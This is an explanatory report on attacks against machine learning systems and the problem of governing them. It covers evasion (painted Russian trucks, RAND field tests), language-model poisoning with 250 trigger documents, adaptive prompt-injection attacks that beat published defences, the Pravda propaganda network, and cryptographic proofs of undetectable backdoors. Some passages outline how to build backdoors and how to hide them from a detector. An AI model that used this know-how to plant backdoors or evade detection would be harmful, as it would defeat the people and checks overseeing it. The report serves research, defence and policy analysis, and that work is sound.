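# International governance of attacks on machine learning systems

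## What counts as an attack on a machine learning system?

A machine learning system is a computer program that learns its behaviour from examples instead of following rules written by a programmer. An attack on machine learning is an action that makes such a system fail, give wrong results or leak information by exploiting how it learns. The field that studies these attacks, adversarial machine learning, developed around spam filters in the early 2000s and has since spread to image recognition, speech and chatbots. These attacks matter to states because their armed forces and intelligence services now rely on machine learning to identify targets, sort through images and warn of threats.

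In a recent case from Russia's war in Ukraine, pictures appeared on social media at the end of May 2026 of Russian army trucks with white stripes painted over their dark green paint, including on the wheels and tyres. Ukraine was hitting Russian supply vehicles up to 200 kilometres behind the front, according to the broadcaster RFE/RL, partly with drones whose software may flag an object for a human operator to select. Experts who spoke to RFE/RL thought the stripes were an attempt to confuse that software. *Russian Trucks Get 'Dazzle' Paint To Throw Off AI-Enabled Drones* (Newdick, 2026) compares them to the "dazzle" patterns that Britain's navy painted on warships from 1917 to make their course and speed hard to judge through a periscope. The truck stripes are meant for software rather than people, since a person will spot a striped truck more easily than a plain one. It is unknown whether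 the stripes have saved any trucks.

Such software is vulnerable to this because of how it learns. Training starts with a model, which is a large set of adjustable numbers called parameters, and a collection of examples, such as photographs that people have labelled "truck" or "bus". A training program runs the photographs through the model, compares the answers with the labels, and adjusts the parameters to make the next answers more accurate. After many rounds, the model also labels new photographs well, provided they resemble the old ones. Nobody specifies which features of a truck matter, so the model can rely on any pattern that predicts the label. For Russian vehicles, RFE/RL noted, forest green and the painted letter Z would be obvious candidates. Todd Humphreys, an aerospace engineer at the University of Texas at Austin, said that stripes push a truck "out of distribution", meaning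 that it no longer looks like the training images and the model's answer becomes unreliable. *Machine Vision Arms Race Continues in Ukraine* (2026), from Humphreys's group, the UT Austin Radionavigation Lab, calls this dependence on very specific features "brittleness".

Models can misclassify pictures that look ordinary to people. *Hacking AI* (Lohn, 2020), a primer for policymakers from Georgetown University, describes a photograph of a university building that a common image model labelled "castle" with 85.8 percent confidence. After a series of changes that a person would find difficult to notice, the same model labelled it "triceratops" with 99.9 percent confidence. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features* (Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues, 2019) offers part of the explanation. It found that standard image collections are full of patterns that predict the label very well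 but mean nothing to people. A model that relies on these patterns does well on ordinary tests, but small changes to an image can disrupt the patterns and mislead it.

### The kinds of attack

| Attack | What the attacker does | When it acts | Access it takes | What the victim notices |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Evasion | Alters what a finished system receives, so that it misjudges | In use | Control of the input, such as the object in front of the camera | A wrong answer at most; the input may look normal |
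| Data poisoning | Corrupts the data a system learns from, so that it learns something false or harmful | In training | A way to add or change some training examples | Falling accuracy if the damage is broad, little if it concerns a few chosen cases |
| Backdoor | Plants a hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present | Planted in training, set off in use | Training data, code or the model itself, and later the input | Nothing until the trigger appears |
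| Model extraction | Copies a model's abilities by collecting its answers | In use | The chance to put questions to the model | Perhaps an unusual run of questions; the model works as before |
| Prompt injection | Hides instructions in material that a language model reads, so that it follows them | In use | A place to leave text, such as a web page or an email | Odd answers or actions, whose cause the user may never see |

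Evasion can work with changes that nobody can see, as a textbook example shows. A linear classifier, one of the simplest recognition models, receives an image of 100 by 100 pixels, each with a brightness between 0 and 1. It multiplies each of the 10,000 brightness values by a weight fixed in training, adds up the products, and labels the image "truck" if the total is above zero. Suppose every weight is either +0.01 or −0.01, and a certain photograph of a truck gets a total of 1.0.

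An attacker who knows the weights lowers the brightness of each pixel with a positive weight by 0.02 and raises the brightness of each pixel with a negative weight by the same amount. That is about five steps on the 256-step scale of an ordinary digital image, too little to see. Each change lowers the total by 0.02 × 0.01 = 0.0002, so all 10,000 together lower it by 2.0, from 1.0 to −1.0. People still see a truck in the photograph, but the classifier no longer labels it "truck". Random changes of the same size would mostly cancel out and typically shift the total by about 0.02, a hundredth as much.

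In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) gave a general rule for how much small changes to the inputs can shift a weighted sum. With n inputs, weights of average size m, and a change of at most ε to each input, the sum can change by up to ε × m × n. The same small change to each pixel therefore has a larger effect in images with more pixels. They argued that modern neural networks, which stack many layers of such sums, behave linearly enough to share this weakness. They changed one network's label for a photograph by altering each pixel by no more than 0.007.

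That last step is disputed. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested it and found that networks are unusually non-linear in exactly the directions this attack uses, so the arithmetic above is sound for a linear classifier but only a rough guide to a deep network. *Adversarial Samples Are Not Created Equal* (2026) separates altered inputs that exploit the brittle patterns Ilyas and colleagues described from others that exploit a weakness specific to one set of parameters.

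What an attacker has to find out depends on whether other models share the target's weakness. Two models trained on similar data probably share brittle patterns, so an attack developed on one may succeed against the other. To exploit a blind spot peculiar to one model, an attacker needs access to that model or the ability to query it. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the catalogue of attacks that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes, describes both routes. Attackers can build a substitute model, develop an attack on it and transfer that attack to the target, or they can query the target directly, typically fewer than 1,000 times.

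Data poisoning requires no access to the finished system. In one of Lohn's examples, an attacker who plans to release a piece of malware first distributes a harmless program that resembles it. An antivirus model that keeps learning from new files comes to treat such programs as safe, and the attacker then releases the malware. Vassilev and colleagues write that an attacker with limited money could control a fraction of the public datasets that developers train on. Routine accuracy checks usually catch indiscriminate damage but miss damage aimed at a handful of cases, which Vassilev and colleagues call notoriously hard to defend against.

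A backdoor is a kind of poisoning that takes effect only when a trigger appears in the input. In the earliest published version, from 2017, researchers added a small patch to some training images and gave those images a false label. The trained model then gave that label to any image with the patch and classified the rest correctly. Lohn imagines a supply system that learns from doctored records to halve a shipment of tank oil to Syria whenever more than 10,000 screws have gone to Kazakhstan. The attacker can then cause a shortage by sending screws to Kazakhstan. Most tools that search a model for triggers assume a fixed pattern. Vassilev and colleagues report that, without some assumption about the attack, a backdoor is indistinguishable from a feature that occurs naturally in the data.

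Model extraction differs in that the victim's system keeps working correctly. An attacker cannot copy the model exactly but can build one that performs about as well on the same task. When the attacker trains another model on the original's answers, engineers also call this distillation. Providers can limit the number of questions or look for suspicious ones, but well-resourced attackers can get around both measures. An attacker can also study the copy to prepare an evasion attack against the original.

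Prompt injection works because a language model receives the user's request and the material it has to read as one run of text, with no firm boundary between an instruction and something to summarise. The NIST catalogue calls the attack "indirect" when the hostile instructions are in that material, as opposed to a user typing them directly. An assistant that only writes summaries can be misled into writing a bad one, but it could do more harm if it can also open files, search the web or run commands.

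The NIST list includes attacks beyond these five, such as membership inference, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to work out whether a particular record was in its training data. An intelligence service that trained a model on secret files would have reason to worry about such an attack.

### Where the line runs

A useful test is whether the method depends on the target having learned from examples. Ordinary hacking exploits a stolen password or a mistake in code that the defender can usually correct. The weakness in a learned system lies in the parameters that also make it work, and Lohn observes that developers often cannot patch it as they would ordinary software. Evasion and poisoning do not require a break-in, but they can occur alongside one. Someone who breaks into a server to alter a training set has both hacked the server and poisoned the model. Someone who copies the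 parameters off that server has committed theft, not extraction.

Jamming overwhelms a radio link or a sensor with noise, and it works even on receivers that don't use machine learning. Software that recognises targets on board a drone is partly a response to jamming, because it makes the drone less dependent on a constant link to its operator. Camouflage hides a thing from any observer, including people. The dazzle trucks don't fit that description, and Newdick points out that their paint only makes sense where no Ukrainian is likely to be watching, even through a camera.

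An attack counts if its target is a machine learning system, whether or not the attacker uses AI. A faked video that deceives voters is outside the subject because it uses AI without attacking a learned system. Fraudsters do attack one when they present a faked face to an automatic identity check, as some did in 2020 to claim American unemployment benefits. Military writers also use a wider term, counter-AI, for any means of defeating an opponent's AI, which would include jamming a drone or bombing the computers that support it.

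Some cases are hard to classify. In 2023 Russia began laying tyres on the wings of parked bombers. At a September 2024 CSIS panel, *AI and Advanced Technologies in the Fight*, Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, said that many computer-vision models have difficulty recognising an aircraft with tyres on top. Moore did not mention Russia. The defence news site The War Zone made the connection in *Russia Covering Aircraft With Tires Is About Confusing Image-Matching Missile Seekers*, an article mostly about missiles whose seekers compare what is in front of them with a stored library of images. Against a model trained on photographs of aircraft, the tyres are evasion. If the seeker uses fixed matching rules rather than a learned model, they are ordinary disguise. Inspecting the airfield would not settle the question, because the answer depends on how the opponent's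 weapon works, which even the people laying the tyres may not know.

Russia has also painted the outlines of aircraft on its airfields. Justin Bronk of the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British think tank, thought the likely aim was to divert attack drones that use simple image recognition (*Russia painted fake fighter jets at its airfields, new satellite images show*, RUSI). This fits the definition of evasion, although the painting is meant to make the system detect an aircraft that isn't there rather than miss a real one. It is also a much older kind of military deception, because a painted bomber can fool a hurried human analyst too. A rule against evasion that covered these paintings would also cover a good deal of ordinary military deception.

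Propaganda sites written for chatbots instead of human readers can affect them in three ways. If a state publishes thousands of false articles so that developers will gather them into training data, that is data poisoning, much like Lohn's harmless program. If a chatbot looks up one of the articles while answering a question and repeats it, the page has not changed the model; the chatbot has relied on a bad source. If the page contains hidden instructions to the chatbot, that is prompt injection. A single site could do all three. Its owner could also say that it merely published opinions, which would be hard to refute in the second case.

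### What an attacker needs

Attacking a learned system requires knowledge of the target, a method, and a way to deliver it. All three are easy to obtain for the striped trucks. Russian units need only guess that the drones' software learned from pictures of ordinary trucks, the method is a pattern those pictures lack, and delivery takes white paint. The advantage is also short-lived. Humphreys expects Ukraine to have to retrain on thousands of images of dazzle-painted vehicles, after which Russia can change the pattern and Ukraine would have to retrain again.

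More precise attacks require more knowledge of the system. The worked example assumed a white-box attack, in which the attacker knows every weight. In a black-box attack, the attacker can only submit inputs and see the outputs. Outsiders normally can't do even that with an enemy's targeting system, so a state would have to rely on espionage, captured equipment or a guess that the system resembles some public model. Lohn describes attackers who break into the company that designed a drone and steal the model without ever touching the drone.

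Method is the most public of the three. Vassilev and colleagues counted more than 11,000 papers on the subject on a single preprint server between 2021 and July 2024, and Lohn wrote in 2020 that attack code had already spread widely. Delivery is harder than it appears. A printed pattern has to keep working as distance, angle and light change, and a poisoned article has no effect unless it enters the dataset the opponent uses. The same method can work against many systems, but attackers mostly have to acquire knowledge and work out delivery again for each one.

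States that want to restrain such a capability have several instruments. A treaty is a written agreement that binds the states that join it under international law. Arms control treaties limit the development, possession or use of a weapon, and they rely on verification, meaning checks that the other side cannot easily falsify. A norm is a shared expectation about conduct that carries no legal penalty, and Lohn suggested that the United States could lead by setting norms of restraint. A code of conduct writes such expectations down for states, companies or a profession to adopt voluntarily. Deterrence requires no agreement. A state discourages an attack by making it likely to fail (denial) or by threatening consequences for the attacker (punishment), which requires identifying the attacker.

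## How well do these attacks work outside the laboratory, and which states have used them?

Whether restraint is worth negotiating depends partly on how well these attacks would work against a real opponent. The RAND Corporation, a research institute that does much of its work for the US armed forces, studied one kind of evasion in *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues, 2022). The researchers examined whether an enemy could hide a valuable object from American systems that search surveillance data with machine learning. They concluded that such attacks were possible in theory but infeasible in most cases, and that they threatened the Pentagon less than academic papers implied. Lohn, who had warned policymakers about the same weaknesses in a 2020 primer, worked on the study.

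### RAND's tests

Zhang and colleagues imagined US forces looking for a single high-value target with cameras, imaging radar and intercepted communications. People could look at only a small part of the data, so software would sort it and flag items for them to check. The team assumed that the enemy would have to fool the software with physical things such as paint, stickers or reflectors, since an enemy who had already broken into the network carrying the images could do more destructive things than alter a few pixels.

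To find out how much an attacker needs to know, Zhang and colleagues trained a small network to sort simple photographs, which it did with 73 percent accuracy. An attacker with full knowledge of the network cut that to 8 percent. An attacker who knew neither the training data nor the design, and who built a substitute with the wrong design, still cut it to 18 percent. Secrecy therefore gave this network little protection, although the researchers warned that the model and images were simple and that results would vary from case to case.

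The attack was much harder to carry out outdoors. The team drove a Jeep around a site with dense foliage and open desert while a drone filmed it, with and without printed patches, from heights of up to 400 feet. To favor the attacker, they designed the patches with complete knowledge of the three detection models. Detection fell to nearly zero when they added the patches to the images digitally. In the real footage, the patches worked only below about 100 feet, because above that height the camera could not capture the pattern clearly.

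Zhang and colleagues estimated that a patch would have to be at least the size of a football field to work against a surveillance aircraft flying at 25,000 feet and watching from 250 kilometres away. That is too large for a moving vehicle to carry. Video makes hiding harder still. If a patch fools the model in 99 percent of frames, then at 30 frames a second the model still recognises the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds, which is often enough to track it.

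For radar, they simulated small metal reflectors on top of vehicles. The model's score for finding and naming vehicles fell from 57 to 32 percent, but recovered to 56 percent after retraining on images with reflectors. Reflectors also show up as bright spots, which can draw attention to the vehicles. For intercepted speech, they compared a sophisticated attack with crude ones on a system that recognises who is talking. The system identified Mandarin speakers correctly 82 percent of the time. This fell to 70 percent under the sophisticated attack, 56 percent with added static, and 32 percent when the recording's sampling rate was lowered. They nevertheless singled out speech as the area where more advanced attacks might be getting close to practical use, because newer methods worked when played aloud in quiet rooms, without inside knowledge of the system.

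Zhang and colleagues tested only attempts to hide something, not decoys or data poisoning. They also note that their preferred defence, combining several kinds of sensor, does not help when more than one system fails on the same unusual case. This is why a self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, although it carried a camera, radar and a laser scanner.

### What has changed since 2022

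Like RAND, *Surveying the Operational Cybersecurity and Supply Chain Threat Landscape* (2025) argues that an attacker who already has access to the computers can often achieve more with a conventional cyberattack than with a mathematically designed attack.

The objection about distance has weakened, because cheap drones now view their targets from much closer than surveillance aircraft do. According to RFE/RL, the American-made Hornet drones that Ukraine flies against Russian trucks cost $6,000 each, and one operator could oversee several of them. A drone closing in on a truck will probably get close enough for a pattern to have an effect, but its software may have flagged the truck well before then.

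Most drones still have a human pilot, and stripes are unlikely to fool a person, according to Infobae's *Cómo esconderse de los drones asesinos* (2026), a Spanish version of an article from The Economist. But Ukraine aims to build 10 million drones this year, and software will take over more of the work as the numbers grow. An attack that rarely works now could therefore become useful even if the attack itself doesn't improve.

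Armed forces have also begun to use language models, which RAND's tests did not include. The Pentagon is adopting commercial ones through its GenAI.mil platform, according to the trade publication ExecutiveGov. Developers train such models partly on text from the public web, so an attacker can try to poison them by publishing text there.

### Poisoning and injecting language models

Researchers used to measure this kind of poisoning as a share of the training data, which made large models look safe. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens (words or pieces of words), poisoning 0.1 percent of the data would take 260 million tokens, or about 155,000 documents of 1,680 tokens each.

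Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, tested whether the number of poisoned documents matters more than their share of the training data. The team, mostly from Anthropic, the UK AI Security Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, trained 72 language models from scratch. The models had between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and the larger ones received proportionally more text. The team mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training data. Each contained ordinary text, then the trigger word "sudo" (a common computer command), then several hundred random tokens, to teach the model to produce gibberish after the trigger.

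Adding 250 poisoned documents to the training text was enough to backdoor models of every size tested, but adding 100 was not. The backdoored models wrote normally until the trigger appeared, then produced gibberish. The largest model was trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest, and the 250 documents made up only 0.00016 percent of its training text. Smaller experiments showed the same pattern for other backdoors, including one that made a model switch from English to German and one that made it comply with harmful requests it would otherwise refuse.

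Souly and colleagues' experiments do not show that anyone can corrupt a leading chatbot with 250 web pages. The models were much smaller than today's leading ones, and the team trained the backdoor to produce gibberish because that was easy to measure during training. Developers also train a model further before releasing it, and the team did not test whether the backdoor would survive that. In the language-switching experiment, more training on clean text slowly weakened the backdoor. The team therefore wrote that they had not demonstrated a complete attack. They also made sure that every poisoned document reached the model, whereas someone who publishes web pages cannot be sure that a developer will train on them.

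Prompt injection doesn't require tampering with a model's training data, and defences against it have performed badly under serious testing. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini et al., 2025) retested 12 published defences against prompt injection and against jailbreaks, in which users themselves try to make a model break its rules. Most of the developers had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but they had usually tried a fixed list of known attacks or general methods not adapted to the defence.

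Nasr and colleagues, who included staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, let the attacker repeatedly revise an attack based on how close the last attempt came. Against most of the defences, this succeeded more than 90 percent of the time. Two defences that emphasise the user's real request let through as few as 1 percent of the standard attacks but more than 95 percent of the adapted ones. The team also ran a contest with over 500 participants, who got past every defence included.

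The researchers gave the attacker plenty of computing power because they were testing whether each defence could hold at all, not how much computing it would take to defeat it. The approach also relies on many attempts with feedback. Anyone can make such attempts on a public chatbot, but an attacker usually can't do so on an enemy's targeting system, so the result applies more to assistants built on commercial models than to weapons.

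Language models did some of the attackers' work in these experiments, such as suggesting attacks and rewriting the promising ones. Skilled people still did better than automated methods in 2025, but models have improved a good deal since, so attacking a chatbot probably takes less expertise now. AI agents could also help with physical attacks by building the substitute model and designing the pattern. They would help less with the main obstacles in RAND's outdoor test, because somebody still has to find out which sensors the opponent uses and put a very large pattern on the ground.

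### The public record of state attacks

There is little public evidence of states attacking each other's machine learning systems, and no publicly known case of one state poisoning another's military model or planting a backdoor in it. *Data Poisoning Primer* (Hershkovitz, 2026) calls poisoning practical and no longer hypothetical, but only one of its four main cases involves a state. The others are a Microsoft chatbot that its users corrupted in 2016, a demonstration with Wikipedia and a public image collection, and a research study on the dosing of a blood-thinning drug.

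Such attacks may be rare because they are difficult or because older methods are cheaper. They may also be more common than they appear. An attacker has little reason to announce a success, and a victim may mistake an attack for an ordinary error or not notice a backdoor that nobody has triggered. The public evidence is too limited to show which explanation is right. Arguments about restraint are therefore limited, because nobody can say how much harm a rule would prevent or whether states are already holding back.

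In the public cases, what somebody did, why they did it and whether it worked are separate questions. Some answers are documented, meaning that outsiders can check the evidence. Others are alleged, resting mainly on an accuser's claim, or inferred from circumstances.

### The Pravda network

The best-studied case is the Pravda network, a large group of websites that republish Russian propaganda in several languages and have no connection with the newspaper Pravda. They publish more than 3.6 million articles a year, according to Volný's Czech report *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*. Few people seem to read them, and The Decoder reported that one of the sites gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

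Researchers have documented the network's publishing and inferred its purpose. Mass production for almost no readers makes more sense if the intended audience is the software that collects text for chatbots. Members of the American Sunlight Project, who coined the term "LLM grooming" for this, wrote of a "potential intent" in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists article *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots*. The Atlantic Council's Digital Forensic Research Lab (DFRLab) is more confident, writing in *Pravda in the pipeline* (2026) that the network is "almost certainly" meant to shape chatbots' answers. DFRLab describes the material as "state-adjacent", a term that does not necessarily mean the Russian government runs the network.

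Whether a Moscow-based network's false stories influence chatbots is disputed. Sadeghi and Blachez (2025), of the misinformation-tracking company NewsGuard, tested ten leading chatbots on 15 of the stories. They reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* that the chatbots repeated the false claims 33 percent of the time.

Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs grooming or data voids*, objected that NewsGuard had not published all its questions, had used obscure ones designed to get past safety filters, and had counted answers that flagged a claim as disinformation together with answers that repeated it. Working from Britain and Switzerland, they asked four chatbots 13 questions several times each and collected 416 answers. Only 5 percent supported the false claim, and 8 percent cited a Pravda site, usually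 with some caution. Nearly all these citations came in reply to very specific questions on subjects that reputable outlets had not covered. Alyukov and colleagues attribute them to "data voids", subjects without good sources, where a chatbot that searches the web uses whatever it finds.

The result depends heavily on which questions the testers ask. For GDI's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026), researchers chose subjects that Kremlin-aligned sites promote and mainstream outlets hardly mention, such as a Ukrainian village that Russia falsely claimed to have captured. Claude Sonnet 5 and Mistral Large repeated contested or false claims in about 70 percent of their answers. Claude presented the claim as true in 28 percent of the answers that repeated it, and Mistral did so in 48 percent. These figures measure the worst case and do not estimate what an ordinary user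 would see.

Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies (2026), in *LLM grooming, measured*, studied conditions closer to ordinary use. Working for a NATO-accredited research centre in Riga, they collected 18,263 election-related answers from four AI assistants around Latvia's 2026 parliamentary election. The assistants cited sources that a hostile state owned or influenced in 34.6 percent of their Russian-language answers, compared with 9.8 percent in English and 4.0 percent in Latvian. The Pravda network accounted for only 1 percent of those citations. Most were to Russian state media and institutions that operate openly, and the figure did not rise before the election. The researchers mainly blame how the assistants choose sources.

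The data-void explanation does not fit all of these findings, since the hostile sources in Latvia appeared most often on well-documented topics. It also does not rule out manipulation, because a state can create a void by inventing an event that no reputable outlet will report. Alyukov and colleagues accept that some voids may be artificial. The evidence suggests that the network can get its claims into answers on obscure subjects, but contributes little to the Russian state material that chatbots cite overall.

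All of these measurements concern what chatbots look up, which a developer can change by blocking sites. In a test on Claude, blocking 191 sites almost entirely removed them from the search results, although GDI had too few answers to tell whether the chatbot agreed with false claims less often. Material that a model has learned in training is much harder to remove. To see whether Pravda articles could reach models through training, DFRLab searched Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages that many developers train on. It held 37 of the network's English-language articles in November 2024 and about 40,000 a year later. These are still a tiny part of the archive, which adds roughly two billion pages in each monthly release.

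DFRLab could not check whether any model had learned the articles. It used a large open model, the 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama, whose training data ended in December 2023, before most of the articles existed. Tests with older propaganda gave mixed results. The model completed a January 2023 article by the Russian state broadcaster RT almost word for word when given its opening. Common Crawl had saved that article at least 17 times. The model reproduced nothing from a site run by Doppelgänger, another Russian influence operation, although the archive held nearly 10,000 of the site's pages. The archive held only empty pages from several Chinese propaganda sites, because its software doesn't run the scripts that load their text.

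DFRLab also makes the broader claim that propaganda has already compromised training data, and it cites the 250-document experiment as evidence that a few pages can compromise a capable model's answers. But in that experiment, Souly and colleagues taught models to respond to a trigger, which is different from changing what a model says about a war. The Pravda network's appearance in chatbots' search results is documented, but poisoning by the network is only alleged.

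### Image-matching weapons in Ukraine

Photographs show the stripes on Russian trucks, and experts have inferred their purpose. RFE/RL reported that newer pictures show swirls instead of stripes, and Infobae notes that some Russian drones now have dazzle patterns too, presumably to confuse Ukrainian interceptors. A spokesperson for Brave1, the Ukrainian government's military technology initiative, said that Ukraine was adapting faster. Neither side has published figures that would confirm or refute this.

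The paint does nothing against heat-sensing cameras, according to Fast Company's *Russia is using a World War I camouflage design* (2026). It is hard to judge how well such a measure works even with good records. A British analysis of the original dazzle ships in 1918 found that submarines attacked painted ships on 1.47 percent of sailings and unpainted ones on 1.12 percent. But 43 percent of the painted ships hit by torpedoes sank, compared with 54 percent of the unpainted ones.

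The tyres on Russian bombers are weaker evidence of an attack on machine learning, because the missiles they are meant to confuse may contain no learned model. Oleniak's *Pentagon explains why Russians protect aircraft and their designs with tires* describes one candidate, Storm Shadow, a cruise missile in Ukraine's arsenal that matches heat images. When The War Zone reported on the tyres in 2023, their effectiveness was unknown, and the outlet said it was also unclear whether the flat bomber shapes painted on airfields would fool a heat sensor. Deception on Russian airfields is documented, but the idea that Russia designed it to defeat learned systems is an inference, and there is no public measure of its success.

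### National programmes

Most of what the United States has made public concerns protecting its own systems. Guidance that its cybersecurity agency issued with partners in 2025 recommends checking where training data came from and testing its quality, and the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 calls for robust systems in national security, according to ExecutiveGov. The Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, has a programme called SABER (Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness) to build a team that attacks American battlefield AI to find its weaknesses. Zhang and colleagues had recommended that the Pentagon keep its models' parameters and training data secret and set up teams that can respond quickly when an attack succeeds.

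A team that can defeat its own side's systems can probably defeat similar foreign ones, so it is reasonable to infer that the United States has some ability to attack other states' military AI. A testing programme is not evidence that it has done so. China publishes much less about its military programmes. A comparable Chinese capability is plausible given the country's strength in AI research, but the evidence for it is weaker. The main public accusation against Chinese organisations comes from American companies, which say Chinese developers have used model extraction to copy their commercial models.

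## Why are these capabilities hard to observe and verify?

Little evidence of state attacks on machine learning systems has reached the public, and rival governments may not know much more. This is a problem for any agreement to limit such attacks, because a state that gives up a weapon wants some assurance that others have too. Verification can provide that assurance without being perfect. *AI Verification* (Mittelsteadt, 2021) quotes the standard set by Paul Nitze, a former US deputy secretary of defense, that a state should detect a militarily significant violation "in time to respond effectively". That standard is difficult to meet for attacks on machine learning for several reasons, some much stronger than others.

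### Small tools and ordinary work

Lohn's team wrote many versions of its attack on the photograph of a university building in one afternoon. None was longer than 20 lines of code, and each ran in about a second on free online computing. A government could do the same on a laptop, so other states would have no factory or unusual purchase to watch for.

This argument is strong for the code, but a military attack also involves other steps. Lohn's team had an exact copy of the target model, as if they had recovered a crashed spy drone. Attackers without a copy need a substitute or repeated access to the target, and those who plan to poison data often have to train a model first to check that the poison works. Patterns for vehicles have to be tested in front of real cameras, as RAND did with its Jeep. Outsiders are more likely to notice these steps than the code, but the steps would look like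 the espionage, AI research and camouflage trials that large armed forces carry out anyway.

The overlap between attack and defence is a harder problem, because engineers can only find out whether a defence works by attacking it. TrojAI, a programme of the US intelligence agencies' research body IARPA, set out to build software that detects "Trojans", another name for backdoors, before anyone uses a model. Testing such software requires models with known backdoors. *Trojan Detection Evaluation*, by Majurski, Juba and colleagues, describes one way to make them, which is to add a few pictures of stop signs with yellow squares on them, each labelled "speed limit sign", to the training data of a model that reads traffic signs. An inspector who found such models in a foreign laboratory could not tell whether the staff wanted to plant backdoors or to find them.

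The system a laboratory practises on is a better clue than its method to whether the work is offensive. A laboratory that practises on a stolen copy of a rival's targeting software looks more like an attacker than one that practises on its own software. But armed forces also routinely study captured weapons in order to defend against them. A state can therefore defend almost any development work as defensive research, but not planting a backdoor in someone else's system.

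### What disclosure gives away

States also hide particular attacks because an opponent who learns of one can prepare for it, as when retraining undid nearly all the effect of RAND's radar reflectors. Detection methods also lose their value once an opponent knows how they work. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a way to read part of a backdoor's trigger phrase from a language model's parameters, without running the model. The method worked on 14 of 14 ordinary backdoors. Khilar then tested it against an attacker who knows which layers it scans, keeps the backdoor's training out of them and fills them with noise. Recovery fell to 0 of 16, and the backdoors with noise in those layers still worked every time. A state that shared its detection tools to prove its good faith would therefore help rivals avoid them.

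Secrecy matters less for the general methods, which are public. Lohn judged that retraining a model takes more resources than finding a new attack, and that defences often stop only a narrow type of attack. For example, a defence against changes that are small on average may fail against changes that are small at every pixel. An attacker who loses one attack pattern can therefore usually find another. A stolen model, an informant at a contractor or a backdoor already in place would be much harder to replace, and another state would most want to count these.

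### Failures that look like accidents

Learned systems often go wrong without an attacker. If most pictures of cows in a training set show them in fields, a model may learn to look for grass instead of cows. Resilience Media (2026) uses this example to explain what TrojAI's researchers call "natural Trojans", flaws that arise by accident in training but that an opponent can exploit. Reese (2026), in *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence (TrojAI) Final Report*, draws attention to how prevalent they are. Finding such a flaw after a failure therefore does not show that anybody planted it.

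If attacks are rare, most of the failures flagged by even a good forensic test would be ordinary faults. Suppose that a country's military AI fails 1,000 times a year and that attacks cause 10 of those failures. These numbers are invented, since no state publishes real ones. A test that catches 90 percent of attacks and wrongly flags 5 percent of ordinary faults would flag 9 attacks and about 50 ordinary faults. A government that accused a rival after every flag would be wrong about 85 percent of the time.

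The general formula for the share of flagged failures that are attacks is

p × d / (p × d + (1 − p) × f)

where p is the share of all failures that attacks cause, d is the share of attacks that the test flags, and f is the share of ordinary faults that it wrongly flags. Here p is 0.01, d is 0.9 and f is 0.05. Raising d to 1, so that the test misses nothing, lifts the result only from 15 to 17 percent. Cutting f to 0.005 lifts it to 65 percent. So does a higher p, because if attacks caused 100 of the 1,000 failures, two thirds of the flagged cases would be attacks. Suspicion is thus much better founded in a war, when a state expects attacks, than in peacetime.

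A second positive test of the same quality would raise the probability from 15 percent to about 77 percent if its errors were independent of the first test's. That is doubtful, since a natural Trojan could mislead both tests. Investigators would still have to establish who carried out the attack. Physical evasion is the easiest attack to verify, because someone can photograph the paint, and poisoning and backdoors are the hardest.

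### Backdoors that no practical test can find

A state cannot always remove this uncertainty by checking its models for backdoors before it uses them. Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022), in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models*, proved that for some models no such check can succeed in a reasonable time. They imagine a bank that pays a company to train a model for approving loans. The bank tests the model on sample applications and finds it accurate. But the company has built in a backdoor that lets it get any application approved by slightly changing the amount requested, and it sells this service to customers.

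One of their proofs applies to any model, as long as the bank can only submit applications and see the answers. It uses digital signatures, which anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can create. The company adds a signature checker to the model, which treats one part of each application as a message and another part as its signature. Ordinary applications fail the check and get the original model's answer, but the company can get a loan approved by inserting a valid signature. To find even one application that the original and altered models treat differently, the bank would have to forge a signature.

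Like most modern cryptography, this proof assumes that one-way functions exist, meaning calculations that are easy to do but infeasible to reverse. The backdoor also survives some further training. But the proof does not guarantee that the checker is hidden from someone who can read the model's parameters, and that person might notice it without being able to trigger it.

Their other main proof covers a bank that can see everything, including the parameters and the training data. It applies only to a simple type of network that calculates many "features" of an input, multiplies each by a trained weight, and adds up the results, answering yes if the total is positive and no if it is negative. Each feature is cos(2π(g·x + b)), where x is the input, b is a random number, and g·x is the sum of the parts of the input after each is multiplied by its own random number.

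A dishonest trainer changes only the random numbers, picking a secret key k and choosing every g so that g·k is very close to a whole number plus a half. Adding k to the input then moves each cosine by half a turn, which reverses its sign. A total of +3 becomes −3, and the network's answer changes from yes to no. Goldwasser and colleagues showed that any efficient test that could distinguish these numbers from honest random ones could also be used to solve certain problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Cryptographers believe these problems are hard, and encryption designed to resist quantum computers relies on them. A variant for another simple network relies instead on the assumption that it is hard to find a hidden cluster in a random network of connections.

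The theorem is narrower than the paper's title suggests. The proof for fully visible models covers networks with a single hidden layer, whereas image and language models have many layers and adjust all of them in training. Goldwasser and colleagues call it a proof of concept and leave open whether such a backdoor would survive further training. The theorem also assumes a dishonest trainer, so it doesn't apply to an outsider who publishes poisoned web pages. A user may also be able to disable a backdoor without finding it, by adding random noise to each input and averaging the answers, although this fails if the attacker's changes to the input are too large relative to the noise.

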